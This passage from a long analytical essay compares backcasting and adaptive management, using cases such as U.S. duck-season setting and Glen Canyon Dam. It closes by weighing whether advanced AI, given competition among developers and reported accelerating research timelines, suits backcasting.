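More recent reviews also report few successes. *Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management* (Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2023) reports that only a few projects have used the method to improve results, although it counted obstacles rather than projects. *Strategic Adaptive Management for Transparency, Accountability and Learning* (Roux, Kingsford and Cockburn, 2025) describes working examples as "extremely rare", but the reviews it cites for this are all more than ten years old.

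Roux and colleagues also describe a long-running programme that the other reviews overlooked. In 1997, scientists, managers and outside stakeholders at Kruger National Park in South Africa agreed on a desired state for the park and broke it down into measurable targets. They also set upper and lower limits for ecological indicators, which managers use to decide when to act or investigate. South Africa's other national parks later adopted the approach. Roux and colleagues have worked with the method themselves and rely partly on that experience, so their evidence that it is used is stronger than their evidence that it has improved the parks. Because the method starts with a vision of the future, its results are also hard to credit to forward planning alone.

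### Setting the duck season

The most commonly cited success of adaptive management is duck hunting in the United States. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service has used it since 1995 to decide how strict the hunting rules should be each year.

The programme for mid-continent mallards began with two scientific disputes. The first was whether hunting deaths are additive, so that each duck shot means one fewer alive in spring, or compensatory, so that up to a point hunters shoot ducks that would have died over the winter anyway. The second was whether crowding greatly or only slightly reduces the number of young that ducks raise. Combining the two possible answers to each question gave four models. The most cautious combined additive deaths with a weak effect of crowding, because a population of that kind recovers slowly from heavy hunting.

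The four models started with equal weight. Each year they predict the size of the next spring's breeding population, and survey crews then count the ducks. Models that predicted the count well gain weight and the others lose it, as in the shorebird example.

Before officials choose the season, a computer calculates the decision rule. For each combination of duck numbers and ponds on the Canadian prairies, it works out which of a few sets of regulations, from a closed season to a liberal one, would give the largest harvest over the long run. The calculation averages the models by weight and gives less value to harvests that would push the population below a target.

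Johnson and Pine, in *Governing for Learning*, call the programme one of the most technically sophisticated and long-running of its kind. Johnson has been writing about it for at least a decade. Its managers set out to maximise the sustainable harvest, but reconsidered that goal when they realised that stakeholders cared more about how many people hunt and how satisfied they are. Holling had warned that goals would change in this way.

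The programme has been less successful at coordinating with wetland protection. A 2012 revision of the continental waterfowl plan called for managing harvest and habitat together, but Johnson and Pine report that different authorities still run them. This matters because water on the prairies affects duck numbers much more than hunting does at current levels, according to scientists cited by the conservation group Ducks Unlimited in 2026. That year's survey found 5.9 million mallards, 11 per cent fewer than in 2025 and 26 per cent below the long-term average, according to HuntingLife. The models still support a liberal season for 2027–28.

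These figures show that the programme's success is narrow, but not that the hunting rules failed, since the rules can't control how much water the ponds hold. The programme has given officials a consistent way to set hunting seasons and learn from the results. But nobody kept setting seasons the old way for comparison, so it's hard to say how many more ducks, or satisfied hunters, there are because of it.

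Setting duck hunting seasons also suited the method unusually well, because officials have to choose a season every year whatever they believe about ducks, and one that is slightly too long or too short does little lasting harm. In 2026 the government stopped requiring a new federal rule each year. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons* says that officials will continue to make harvest decisions annually.

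### Floods and cold water at Glen Canyon Dam

The programme at Glen Canyon Dam, on the Colorado River in northern Arizona, has produced more mixed results. The dam traps sand that used to build beaches in the Grand Canyon downstream. According to the U.S. Geological Survey (2026), the river there now receives less than 5 per cent of the sand it received before the dam.

Managers have tried to rebuild the beaches with artificial floods. Tributaries still wash some sand into the river, and a few days of high water can lift it from the riverbed onto the banks. Grand Canyon Trust's *How Grand Canyon High-flow Experiments Work* counts nine such floods since 1996, with peak releases of 30,000 to 45,000 cubic feet per second.

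Since 2012 the managers have linked the floods to the sand supply. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Long-Term Experimental and Management Plan* explains that they may plan a flood for the autumn if enough sand enters from the Paria River between July and November of that year. The Bureau, which runs the dam, released floods in autumn 2012, 2013, 2014, 2016 and 2018, and in April 2023. The Department of the Interior made the final decision each time.

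The floods build sandbars, but a summary of a February 2026 meeting attributes a decline in the amount of sand high on the banks to infrequent floods and continuing erosion (Bureau of Reclamation, 2026). According to a presentation from the same month (Bureau of Reclamation, 2026), the river has lost more than 28 million tonnes of sand since 1963, mainly during three or four periods of high releases from the dam. About 12 million tonnes of that went in the late 1990s, soon after the first experimental flood. Managers have learned how to move sand onto beaches, but dam operations at other times can undo the benefit. The Bureau decided against a flood in autumn 2025.

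Other experiments produced surprises. On summer weekends in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2022, the dam's operators held the flow steady so that insect eggs laid at the water's edge would not dry out. They expected more midges, which fish eat. In the first three years midges did not increase, but caddisflies did. Walters wrote in a 2011 conference abstract, *Surprise and Opportunity in Adaptive Management of the Grand Canyon Aquatic Ecosystem*, that none of the canyon experiments had yet given clear guidance for management. He blamed inadequate monitoring and simultaneous natural changes, but still thought the surprises valuable. *Surprise and opportunity for learning in Grand Canyon* (Melis, Walters and Korman, 2015) describes what people had learned since 1995 as critical to the long-term plan for the dam.

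The latest experiment shows that the method can work well but can also easily stop. As drought lowered the reservoir, warm surface water began to pass through the dam, carrying smallmouth bass. If the river below is warm enough, the bass can breed there and threaten the humpback chub, a protected native fish. In 2024 managers cooled the river by releasing water from deeper in the reservoir. This water bypassed the turbines, so utilities had to spend $19 million on replacement electricity.

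In 2025 the managers started later and cooled a shorter stretch of river. They expected this to require less than a quarter as much water to bypass the turbines. The cost fell to 6.5 million dollars. Officials say the releases prevented the bass from spawning in both years. The managers had tested an action, seen it work and found a cheaper way to do it, which is what adaptive management is supposed to achieve.

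Under the plan for 2025, three consecutive days with an average river temperature above 60°F (about 16°C) would trigger cool releases. By August 2026, the river had regularly exceeded that temperature for more than a month and had reached about 69°F. Associated Press' *Officials will not release cool water from Colorado River* (2026) reports that the Bureau refused to release cool water because of concerns about hydropower. The Bureau promised to continue other measures, such as removing bass.

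This may have been a reasonable choice. The reservoir was only about 23 per cent full, electricity was already expensive, chub numbers had been high in February, and warm water had helped the chub grow faster. But reaching the threshold did not commit anyone to act, because the Bureau describes it as a point at which it "considers" recommending a release. Two of the Bureau's own staff, Kubly and Knowles, had written years before in *Making the Connection from Monitoring and Evaluation to Adjustment* that moving from evidence to a change in policy is especially hard when the change conflicts with what stakeholders value or burdens some of them much more than others.

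### Why so few plans become experiments

Monitoring is expensive, and the funding has to continue after a program launches. An experiment with several treatments needs measurements at many sites, and counting rare animals costs far more than measuring water temperature. California's law on marine reserves required an adaptive approach, and many people took part in choosing the sites. But Walters points out in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes* that there was little commitment to finding out whether the reserves worked. Some costs can be reduced, as when researchers paid fishing lodge owners to collect data on more than a dozen lakes in British Columbia.

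The results also arrive slowly, because populations of fish, birds and mammals may take a decade or two to respond fully. Today's users therefore bear the costs, while the next generation gets most of the information. Walters notes that experiments seldom look worthwhile when economists discount future benefits at the usual rates of 3 per cent a year or more. A benefit of 100 million dollars in 20 years counts as 55 million today at 3 per cent, and as 26 million at 7 per cent. Månsson and colleagues add that where climate and land use are changing quickly, the lessons may come too late to use.

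Managers have their own reasons to delay experiments. The people who lose money from an experiment complain at once, and a bad result is public, whereas a manager who waits may see the problem go away or pass to a successor. Walters therefore considered inaction a rational choice for many officials. Agency staff also told him that they had to sound certain to be believed. Johnson and Pine think this reluctance to act gets worse over time, because agencies that reward caution will promote cautious people.

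When managers weigh the cost of an experiment, they tend to leave out what they could lose by waiting. Nuclear plants on the Hudson River drew in and killed young fish, and their owners and environmental groups disagreed about how much this mattered. Walters discusses a proposal to coordinate the plants' refuelling shutdowns so that they took in many fish one year and few the next. The experiment would have cost several million dollars a year. Environmental groups wanted cooling towers, which could have cost a billion dollars. If there was a 10 per cent chance that a court or legislature would order the towers, the owners faced an expected cost of 100 million dollars, enough to run the experiment for 20 years at 5 million a year. But the owners had no reliable way to tell whether the chance was 10 per cent or 1 per cent.

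The law can obstruct adaptive management even when managers are willing to try it. American courts, for example, rejected adaptive water plans for lacking firm commitments. Laws can also stay in force after the conditions they were written for have changed. The barnacle goose was once threatened in Europe and is now the continent's most abundant goose, but Månsson and colleagues report that its legal protection makes it impossible to set a goal of reducing its numbers, even though hunters may shoot much less common species. In the Florida Everglades, some protected birds have done well under the existing water regime, so an experiment to restore natural flooding could harm them.

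Finally, an agency can use the method's name to put off a decision. In seven of Walters's 25 cases, further research and increasingly detailed modelling replaced the experiment. He observed that "more research is needed" is always a convenient answer for an agency that would rather not choose. Other agencies acted, but not in a way that let them learn from the results. On the Columbia River, dam operators gave up more than $40 million worth of electricity a year to send extra water downstream in spring, hoping that more young salmon would survive. Ocean conditions and hatchery practices were changing at the same time, so nobody could isolate the effect of the extra water. Walters suggested alternating extra water with normal flows, which would have cost less and taught them more.

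Månsson and colleagues reviewed 65 papers and found that 73 per cent of the obstacles supported by evidence were problems within the management process, such as unclear goals, lack of money or poor communication. Law and institutions accounted for 14 per cent, and the ecosystem itself for 13 per cent. It's still hard to know which obstacle matters most, because these percentages show only how often researchers reported each kind, and a single law can stop a project that has survived repeated communication problems.

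### Whether the method or the institutions failed

Supporters reply that adaptive management cannot fail where nobody has carried it out. Westgate and colleagues attribute the shortage of projects to the difficulty of carrying them out and say no other approach is clearly better. Johnson and Pine blame institutions that were not designed to learn.

The 16 adaptive management plans that Walters saw disappear or stall are not evidence that experiments give wrong answers. Where managers did run experiments, they sometimes learned things they could hardly have learned otherwise, such as how to stop bass breeding below a dam for a third of the original cost. Even a plan that goes no further than a model can be useful. On the Kootenai River, Walters and a colleague used a model to test explanations for the decline of the white sturgeon. In the model, loss of backwater habitat would have caused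 the decline many years before it happened, and loss of nutrients several years after, so managers could avoid spending money on restoring either to save the sturgeon.

The evidence on projects that did go ahead is also thin. The rat paper cites a review by Rist and colleagues in which fewer than 5 per cent of the studies reported successful implementation and none quantified the benefits or costs. So the defence that adaptive management works when people do it properly relies on a few successful cases, which people writing about a method are more likely to choose.

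Anyone choosing a method also has to work with the institutions that exist, so an estimate of its value should include the plans that never lead to an experiment. Similarly, when many patients stop taking a drug, medical researchers usually count everyone who was assigned it, because a doctor deciding whether to prescribe it needs to know what happens to patients who may stop. Suppose planning an adaptive programme costs 1 million dollars and a completed experiment is worth 3 million after its own costs. If 7 plans in 25 lead to an experiment, as in Walters's cases, the average plan returns 840,000 dollars, less than it cost. For the planning to break even, a completed experiment would have to be worth about 3.6 million. If only the two well-designed experiments had any value, each would have to be worth 12.5 million.

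These odds come from programmes on rivers and coasts, where many agencies and interests compete, and they would be better for something like managing duck hunting. Agencies could also improve the odds by starting a programme only when it has money for monitoring and someone with the authority to act on the results.

Backcasting also produces plans that nobody carries out, but its reviewers have judged it more gently. Quist counted a research programme that grew out of a backcast as follow-up, whereas Walters counted research that replaced an experiment as a failure. By Quist's standard, at least 14 of Walters's 25 exercises had an effect, because seven led to experiments and seven led to more research. The Dutch household project would fail by Walters's standard, the protein project probably would too, and the land-use project would pass only in part, because some farms changed what they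 grew.

Researchers have also checked adaptive management more thoroughly than backcasting. Westgate and colleagues reviewed the literature to see whether each project had monitored its results and changed course. Nobody seems to have checked the 753 backcasting papers that Kishita and colleagues counted to see how many of the pathways anyone began to follow and how many milestones they met. Until someone does, the shortage of documented backcasting failures is weak evidence that backcasting fails less often.

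## How to tell which direction suits a problem

Neither method has a record that justifies using it for every problem, so the choice depends on the problem. The best-known guide is *Essence of Backcasting* (1996) by Karl Dreborg, a Swedish futures researcher, which lists five conditions that favour working backward. As Quist restates them, the problem is complex and persistent, it needs major change, dominant trends are part of it, it involves externalities (costs that fall on people outside a transaction) that markets do not solve, and the horizon is long enough for people to develop and choose real alternatives.

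Dreborg had sustainability in mind and found that it met all five conditions. Other problems meet only some of them, so it helps to know why each one matters.

### Dreborg's five conditions

A complex and persistent problem involves many organisations, and each one's next step often makes sense only if the others take theirs. In the heating example, students won't train as heat-pump installers unless they expect firms to hire them, and firms won't expand without customers. A shared end state gives them all something to prepare for. An organisation that decides alone has less need of one. *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation* (Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy, 2006) contrasts the usual backcast, which covers several sectors and 30 years or more, with decision analysis, which usually helps a single decision maker with a well-defined question over less than five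 years. For example, an electricity company choosing among three sites for a substation should just compare them.

Complexity can also count against backcasting. Cognitive Edge, a consultancy, objects that forecasting and backcasting both assume causality, while in a complex adaptive system the same thing happens twice only by accident. A planner can learn which way such a system tends to move, but cannot trace a chain of causes back from a goal. In an earlier post, the firm observed that backcasts often deal with subjects like energy, where engineers can work out whether a step is feasible even if nobody knows whether politicians will accept it. The choice of direction therefore depends on where the complexity comes from. A common goal helps when many organisations have to act together, but an experiment is likely to help more when nobody knows what an action will do, as in Holling's forests.

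Working backward suits problems that need major change, because small improvements made first can be wasted. A railway that wants to carry slightly more freight can lengthen its sidings. If it wants to carry three times as much, it may need a new line, in which case it should not spend money on sidings first. Standard appraisal can miss this. Briefing notes from the University of Exeter quote guidance that the usual techniques are most appropriate where a project leaves the wider economy, including prices, unchanged.

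Ordinary regulation eased some of the pollution from Dutch transport in the 1990s, but not all of it. Geurs and van Wee (2004), in *Backcasting as a Tool for Sustainable Transport Policy Making*, report that car traffic grew by about 25 per cent during the decade. Vehicle emissions of carbon monoxide still fell by 42 per cent and nitrogen oxides by 24 per cent, because European exhaust standards became stricter. These cuts did not require drivers to change their habits or regulators to picture life in 2030. The standards did not cover carbon dioxide, and emissions of it rose by about 30 per cent although the government had wanted no growth. Nitrogen oxides also fell far less than the government had planned, and the backcast that Geurs and van Wee describe aimed at a 90 per cent cut. A problem that ordinary regulation can ease may therefore still need major change if the goal is ambitious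 enough.

Backcasting suits problems that dominant trends help cause, because a plan based on forecasts will accommodate those trends. In *Back to the Future*, Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014) looked for a way to run the Danish Region of Zealand entirely on its own renewable energy by 2050. Without intervention, they expected annual energy demand to rise from 96 petajoules in 2008 to 187, but the region's renewable resources came to only 129. Any combination of wind farms and biogas plants would therefore fall at least 58 petajoules short. The plan had to begin by breaking the trend of rising demand, which savings and better efficiency could cut to 75 petajoules. Backcasting is less useful when a trend already leads where people want to go. Solar power, for example, grew much faster than the IEA's 2012 climate scenario required, so a government that wanted only more solar power would have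 gained little from working back from 2035.

Externalities matter because people who plan step by step usually respond to prices. A haulier who pays nothing for the harm done by exhaust fumes has little reason to buy cleaner lorries. This seems the weakest of Dreborg's five reasons, though, because a government can often charge for the harm. When Stockholm began charging drivers to enter the inner city, traffic into it fell by about a fifth almost at once, and the city didn't need a long-term vision of its streets first. An externality is a reason to intervene, but it favours backcasting mainly where a price alone won't produce the alternative, such as a tram line that must be built before drivers can switch to it.

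A long horizon gives people time to replace equipment and change rules. Geurs and van Wee allow at least 15 to 30 years for renewing a stock of vehicles, ships and aircraft. They say their target year of 2030 could have been later but not much earlier. A water company facing a drought this summer does not meet this condition, because it has to share out the water in its reservoir now, whatever system it wants in 30 years.

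Even a problem that meets all five conditions may suit a forward approach. Climate change meets them all, yet Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, recommend acting in increments. Governments discount the future irrationally even when they know they must act soon, so Levin and colleagues look for policies that are hard to reverse, build support over time and gradually cover more people. For instance, a government might pay households for the solar power they sell. Every household that buys panels then has a reason to oppose any attempt by the next government to cut the payments. A planner can design such a policy without a picture of 2050 but still needs some idea of the right direction.

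### Goals, authority and mistakes

Dreborg's list does not include whether anyone can describe a solution. Geurs and van Wee cite an OECD finding that forecasting appeals to policymakers when goals are controversial, unknown or apparently out of reach. Kishita and colleagues seem to hold the opposite view, since they count conflicts of values among stakeholders as a sign that backcasting is suitable.

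People may disagree about the means or about the goal. Landlords and tenants can argue over who should pay for heat pumps and still agree on an emissions target. A disagreement about the goal is harder to plan around. A 2026 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog gives the example of higher minimum pay with shorter working hours, which most employees would welcome and businesses would probably resist. A backcast can show both sides what that future would require, but it can't make them agree on the goal.

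Agreement on a distant goal may also be shallow. Cognitive Edge's earlier post says that consensus is easier to reach beyond the short term, where changing policy is politically damaging. One way to test an agreement is to describe five or six possible outcomes and ask each party separately which would count as success. If their answers differ widely, they have agreed on little more than the wording of the goal.

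Backcasting also needs someone who can steer toward the goal. The Region of Zealand, which contains 17 municipalities, has no significant formal authority over energy planning. As Damsø and colleagues acknowledge, municipalities, utilities and state agencies would have to carry out the plan. Such a backcast can still show a municipality what it needs to do, or give it arguments to use with the national government. But the more organisations a pathway depends on, the less reliable its dates are until those organisations have accepted them. Forward planning needs authority too, as the refusal to release cool water at Glen Canyon Dam showed, but at first only enough for the next step.

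How hard a mistake is to undo matters just as much. A council that can reopen a closed street after six months will learn more by closing it than by debating the closure. If it sells land that a tram line would need, it may never get the land back, so it should work out what it might want the land for before selling. The hardest cases combine permanent steps with an unsettled goal. In those cases, a planner can still work back from failures that everyone wants to avoid, as the town with the sea wall does, and postpone any step that would rule out an option some people value.

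Levin and colleagues want policies that later governments will struggle to repeal, which is sensible only if the direction is right. Damsø and colleagues left some room for error in their 2050 energy system for Zealand. It would produce more electricity and heat than the region needs, so its operators could give up some efficiency for flexibility if something unforeseen happened.

### How many routes a planner has to examine

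Working backward is appealing partly because there may be fewer routes to search. Suppose a goal is four steps away and a planner has ten options at each step. There are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 10,000, routes forward, and most of them don't lead to the goal. If only two things could come immediately before the goal, only two before each of those, and so on, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16, routes back.

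This advantage depends on having few acceptable end states. If a thousand futures would count as success, the planner has to work back from each of them, and the 16 routes become 16,000. In general, with b options at each of n steps forward, p predecessors at each step back and g acceptable end states, there are bⁿ routes forward and g × pⁿ routes back. Working backward involves fewer routes when g is less than (b/p)ⁿ, which in this example is 5⁴, or 625.

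The planner can also search from both ends and look for a place where they meet. Two steps forward lead to 100 positions and two steps back lead to 4, which makes 104 to examine.

| | Forward only | Backward only | Two steps from each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One end state, two predecessors at each step | 10,000 | 16 | 104 |
| 1,000 end states, two predecessors at each step | 10,000 | 16,000 | 4,100 |
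| One end state, ten predecessors at each step | 10,000 | 10,000 | 200 |

Working backward all the way is best when there is a single goal and only a few situations could lead directly to it. Searching from both ends works better when the goal is loosely defined or can be reached in many ways, which is probably more common in public policy.

The arithmetic of this search assumes that the planner has a correct list of what can lead to what. In real planning, "only two things could come before this" is a claim about cause and effect, and it may be wrong. If the real route runs through a third thing, the backward search will never find it. Other people also change what can lead to what while the planner is working, for example by inventing a cheaper solar panel or repealing a law.

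A plan with four steps and ten options at each step has 10,000 possible routes, but a forward planner makes only about 40 comparisons. They compare ten options, take one, see what happens and then compare the next ten. This works if they can tell after each step whether they are getting closer to the goal, and it can go badly wrong if they can't.

The steps in a backcast are also often all necessary, whereas in the search they are alternatives. The heating plan needs the installers, the factories and the law. If every step back reveals two things that must both happen, the planner has to complete all 16 items at the end. If each has an independent 95 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that all 16 succeed is 44 per cent.

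### The case against distant objectives

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that aiming for an ambitious objective often prevents people from reaching it, because the steps leading to a remarkable result rarely resemble that result. Early electronic computers used vacuum tubes, but the people who developed the tubes were not trying to build a computer. An inventor a century earlier who judged every device by its resemblance to a computer would have had no reason to work on vacuum tubes.

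Their idea grew partly out of Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked and having the computer vary them. Stanley bred a picture of a car from an alien face, whose eyes became the wheels. If he had been trying to make a car from the start, he would probably have passed over the face.

Lehman and Stanley tested the argument in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), using simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, with sensors for the walls and the direction of the exit. The program let each robot drive for a fixed time, then selected some of the networks and altered them slightly to make new ones. One version favoured robots that finished closest to the exit, measured in a straight line. The other, called novelty search, favoured robots that finished far from where others had finished, regardless of their distance from the exit.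 Lehman and Stanley ran each version 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 robots per run.

In the easier of two mazes, novelty search and the version that rewarded closeness to the exit both reliably found a robot that could get out, but novelty search needed about 18,000 attempts on average and the other version about 56,000. The harder maze had dead ends that brought a robot close to the exit but with a wall in between. Rewarding closeness succeeded in only 3 of 40 runs there, and selecting robots at random succeeded in 4. Novelty search succeeded in 39, after about 35,000 attempts on average.

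The losing method went forward from the start and steered by how near the exit seemed, so it was not backcasting. A planner with a map of the maze could trace the route back from the exit without being drawn into the dead ends. The experiment is better evidence against steering by a yearly total. For example, a country could meet its annual target for cutting heating emissions for a few years while shops went on selling gas boilers.

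Stanley and Lehman could reply that nobody knows the steps to an ambitious goal. This is often true of inventions, and planners who backcast from an unknown technology can only guess at what must come before it. But Stanley and Lehman accept that objectives work for modest aims, where people can largely see the remaining steps. Many public plans, even enormous ones, are modest in this sense because they mostly involve installing existing equipment. The Apollo programme still required a good deal of invention, but its engineers knew enough about rockets to divide the journey into parts. Damsø and colleagues mention that Jantsch used Apollo as an example of a field in which planners should set the goal first.

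The maze also has no deadline and no fatal errors. Every robot begins again at the same place, and the 35,000 failures used up only computing time. This meets all three of Holling's conditions for trial and error, since the experimenter survives, the maze is unchanged and it is easy to start again. A country that replaces its heating systems gets roughly one attempt in a generation, and a limit on warming becomes harder to meet with each year spent exploring.

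Novelty search also depends on having a limited space to explore. Outside a maze, there are always more new things to try, most of them useless. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall of the hard maze, so that robots could wander off indefinitely, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 40 runs, compared with 2 for the version that rewarded closeness to the goal.

The argument is strongest for research, where a funder can support many different projects at once and accept that most will fail. A plan may therefore need both approaches. If the heating plan required a kind of heat store that nobody had invented, the government could fund several teams to develop one while working back from year 25 to find the last date for selling boilers.

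### A checklist for planners

A planner should ask the questions below in order, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary. Different parts of the same plan may get different answers.

1. Will present trends and ordinary measures reach the goal in time? If so, neither a backcast nor an elaborate adaptive plan is worth the trouble.
2. Would the people involved agree on which outcomes count as success? If not, list the failures they all want to avoid, work back from those, and plan forward in the meantime.
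3. Can people with relevant knowledge say what must come just before the goal, and what must come before that? Work backward for as long as they can. Where they start guessing, explore several options forward.
4. Which necessary step takes longest? Subtract its lead time from the deadline. If the decision is due soon, settle it before anything else.
5. What would it cost to undo the next step? If little, try it and measure the result. If a lot, first check which later options it would close off.
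6. Will evidence arrive before the next decision is due? If so, agree now on what to measure and what result would change the plan. If not, decide on present knowledge and leave room for error.
7. Who has the authority and the money to take each step? If nobody does, make finding someone the first milestone, or choose a goal that the planner's own organisation can reach.

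## Whether advanced AI meets the conditions for backcasting

Advanced AI fits most of Dreborg's description of a problem suited to backcasting. Many organisations share the problem, some present trends make it worse, and much of the harm could fall on outsiders. The practical conditions are harder to meet because planners may have only a few years, they disagree about what a good outcome would be, and nobody can make every developer follow one plan.

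### A shared problem that ordinary measures may not solve

AI developers face the kind of complex, shared problem that Dreborg had in mind, because a company that slows down alone may just lose customers to competitors that don't. Governments have a similar difficulty. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Britain wants other countries to agree on safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law.

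But AI is also complex in the way Holling's forests were, since nobody can be sure what an intervention will do. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a November 2026 letter to the prime minister from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. The letter says there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. AI meets the condition as a coordination problem, since a diplomat can work back from a treaty to the talks that must come before it. But nobody yet knows which experiments would produce a reliably safe superhuman system, so AI doesn't meet the condition as a technical problem.

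The institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems, which suggests that AI needs major change. However, ordinary measures seem to have been enough so far. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. This is reassuring about those models, but a plan for the AI transition has to cover systems that don't exist yet, so the condition is probably met.

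Externalities of AI are easy to find. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reported that the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits, suggested the use of AI tools. If AI tools were used, the harm fell on the department and the public rather than on the tools' makers.

A government can make developers pay for such harm, but damages deter too little when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could gain $10 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $5 billion and the release looks profitable. AI therefore meets this condition more clearly than Stockholm's traffic did. But a regulator could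 forbid the release without deciding what 2050 should look like, so this is a better argument for regulation than for backcasting.

### Whether competition makes AI less safe

Competition is the dominant trend most likely to be part of the problem with AI, because a developer that spends longer on testing risks falling behind.

Outsiders know less about one risk of AI because companies are competing. In 2026, Anthropic let METR staff study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

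States compete too. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to limit what Chinese developers can build. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a news digest, relays a Bloomberg report that chips Nvidia was not allowed to sell to China had turned up in at least two data centres there. Rivalry can also lead people to accept things they would not otherwise choose. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, writes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first.

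Competition may also make AI safer. Customers can leave a careless company, a careful developer in the lead can set standards for the rest, and one company is less likely to end up with all the power when it has several rivals. Anthropic gave METR its unusual access when many people regarded Anthropic as the leader.

These benefits depend on outsiders being able to tell a careful company from a careless one, which the redactions make harder. In November 2026, the heads of AI at rival companies spoke in favor of human control. Amodei accused them of repeating slogans "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). As a competitor, he has his own reasons to say so, but if he is right, companies can gain by talking about control without providing more of it.

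On balance, the condition holds for safety but not for everything people want from AI. For example, a government that only wanted more capable models for medical research could let the trend continue.

### How much time is left

Energy backcasts usually covered 25 to 50 years, but people planning for advanced AI may have far less.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines the models' scores on many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's best guess is that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

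The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which most work doesn't have. METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

A doubled pace may also keep rising. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more work researchers must do to double the pace of progress. She treats capability as the product of computing power and the quality of the methods. If computing power grows as before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows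 with the square root of labour, so researchers would need to do four to nine times as much work. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra puts the figure today at about ten. Each step is rough, although Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. She calculates that if the gains compound, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

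Forecasts of the key dates differ by decades. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that a panel of experts and skilled forecasters gave a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence. The panel defined it as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts in 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The two forecasts don't directly conflict, because a company could automate its own research well before AI met the panel's definition. The panel also answered in April and May, six months before METR published its findings.

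Planners have 24 years if the panel is right, which is close to the length of an ordinary backcast, but only about one if Lifland and colleagues are right. In that case, the lead time for preparations matters a great deal, as it did for the town with the sea wall. Suppose a system would arrive after eight more years of progress at the old pace, and countries need three years to negotiate an inspection agreement and train the inspectors. If progress is s times as fast as before, they must start within 8/s − 3 years.

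| Pace compared with before | Years until the system arrives | Years left to begin |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 8 | 5 |
| 1.3 times | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 times | 4 | 1 |
| 3 times | 2.7 | Four months too late |

If the pace doubles, the wait halves, but the time left to begin falls by four fifths. Across METR's plausible range, that time varies from more than three years to none.

Very capable AI will probably arrive too soon to meet the condition of a long horizon. Planners can still subtract lead times from a deadline, and this is more urgent when the deadline is close. But a year or two is too short to develop real alternatives and choose among them. The condition may hold for the period afterwards, since schools, pensions and laws could take decades to adjust to machines doing most of the work. However, planners would have to start that backcast from a kind of world nobody has seen.

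### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Predictions that give a date for an advance in AI have often been wrong, some overestimating progress and others underestimating it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by August 2026, and only one had come true. Most of the others overestimated how fast AI would progress, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The sample is very small, and the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest.

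Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a broader set of forecasters on the previous 18 months and found the opposite error. Superforecasters, who have the best record on world events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that readers would have done well to interpret the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months.

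*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt at a detailed forecast. In its scenario, AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027, which Kokotajlo and colleagues considered the most likely year, although their median estimates were later. They wrote the scenario forward, one period at a time, and aimed for accuracy, so it is a forecast and not a backcast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened.

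| Prediction | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open maths problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| AI scores 97% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths (Todd) | 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
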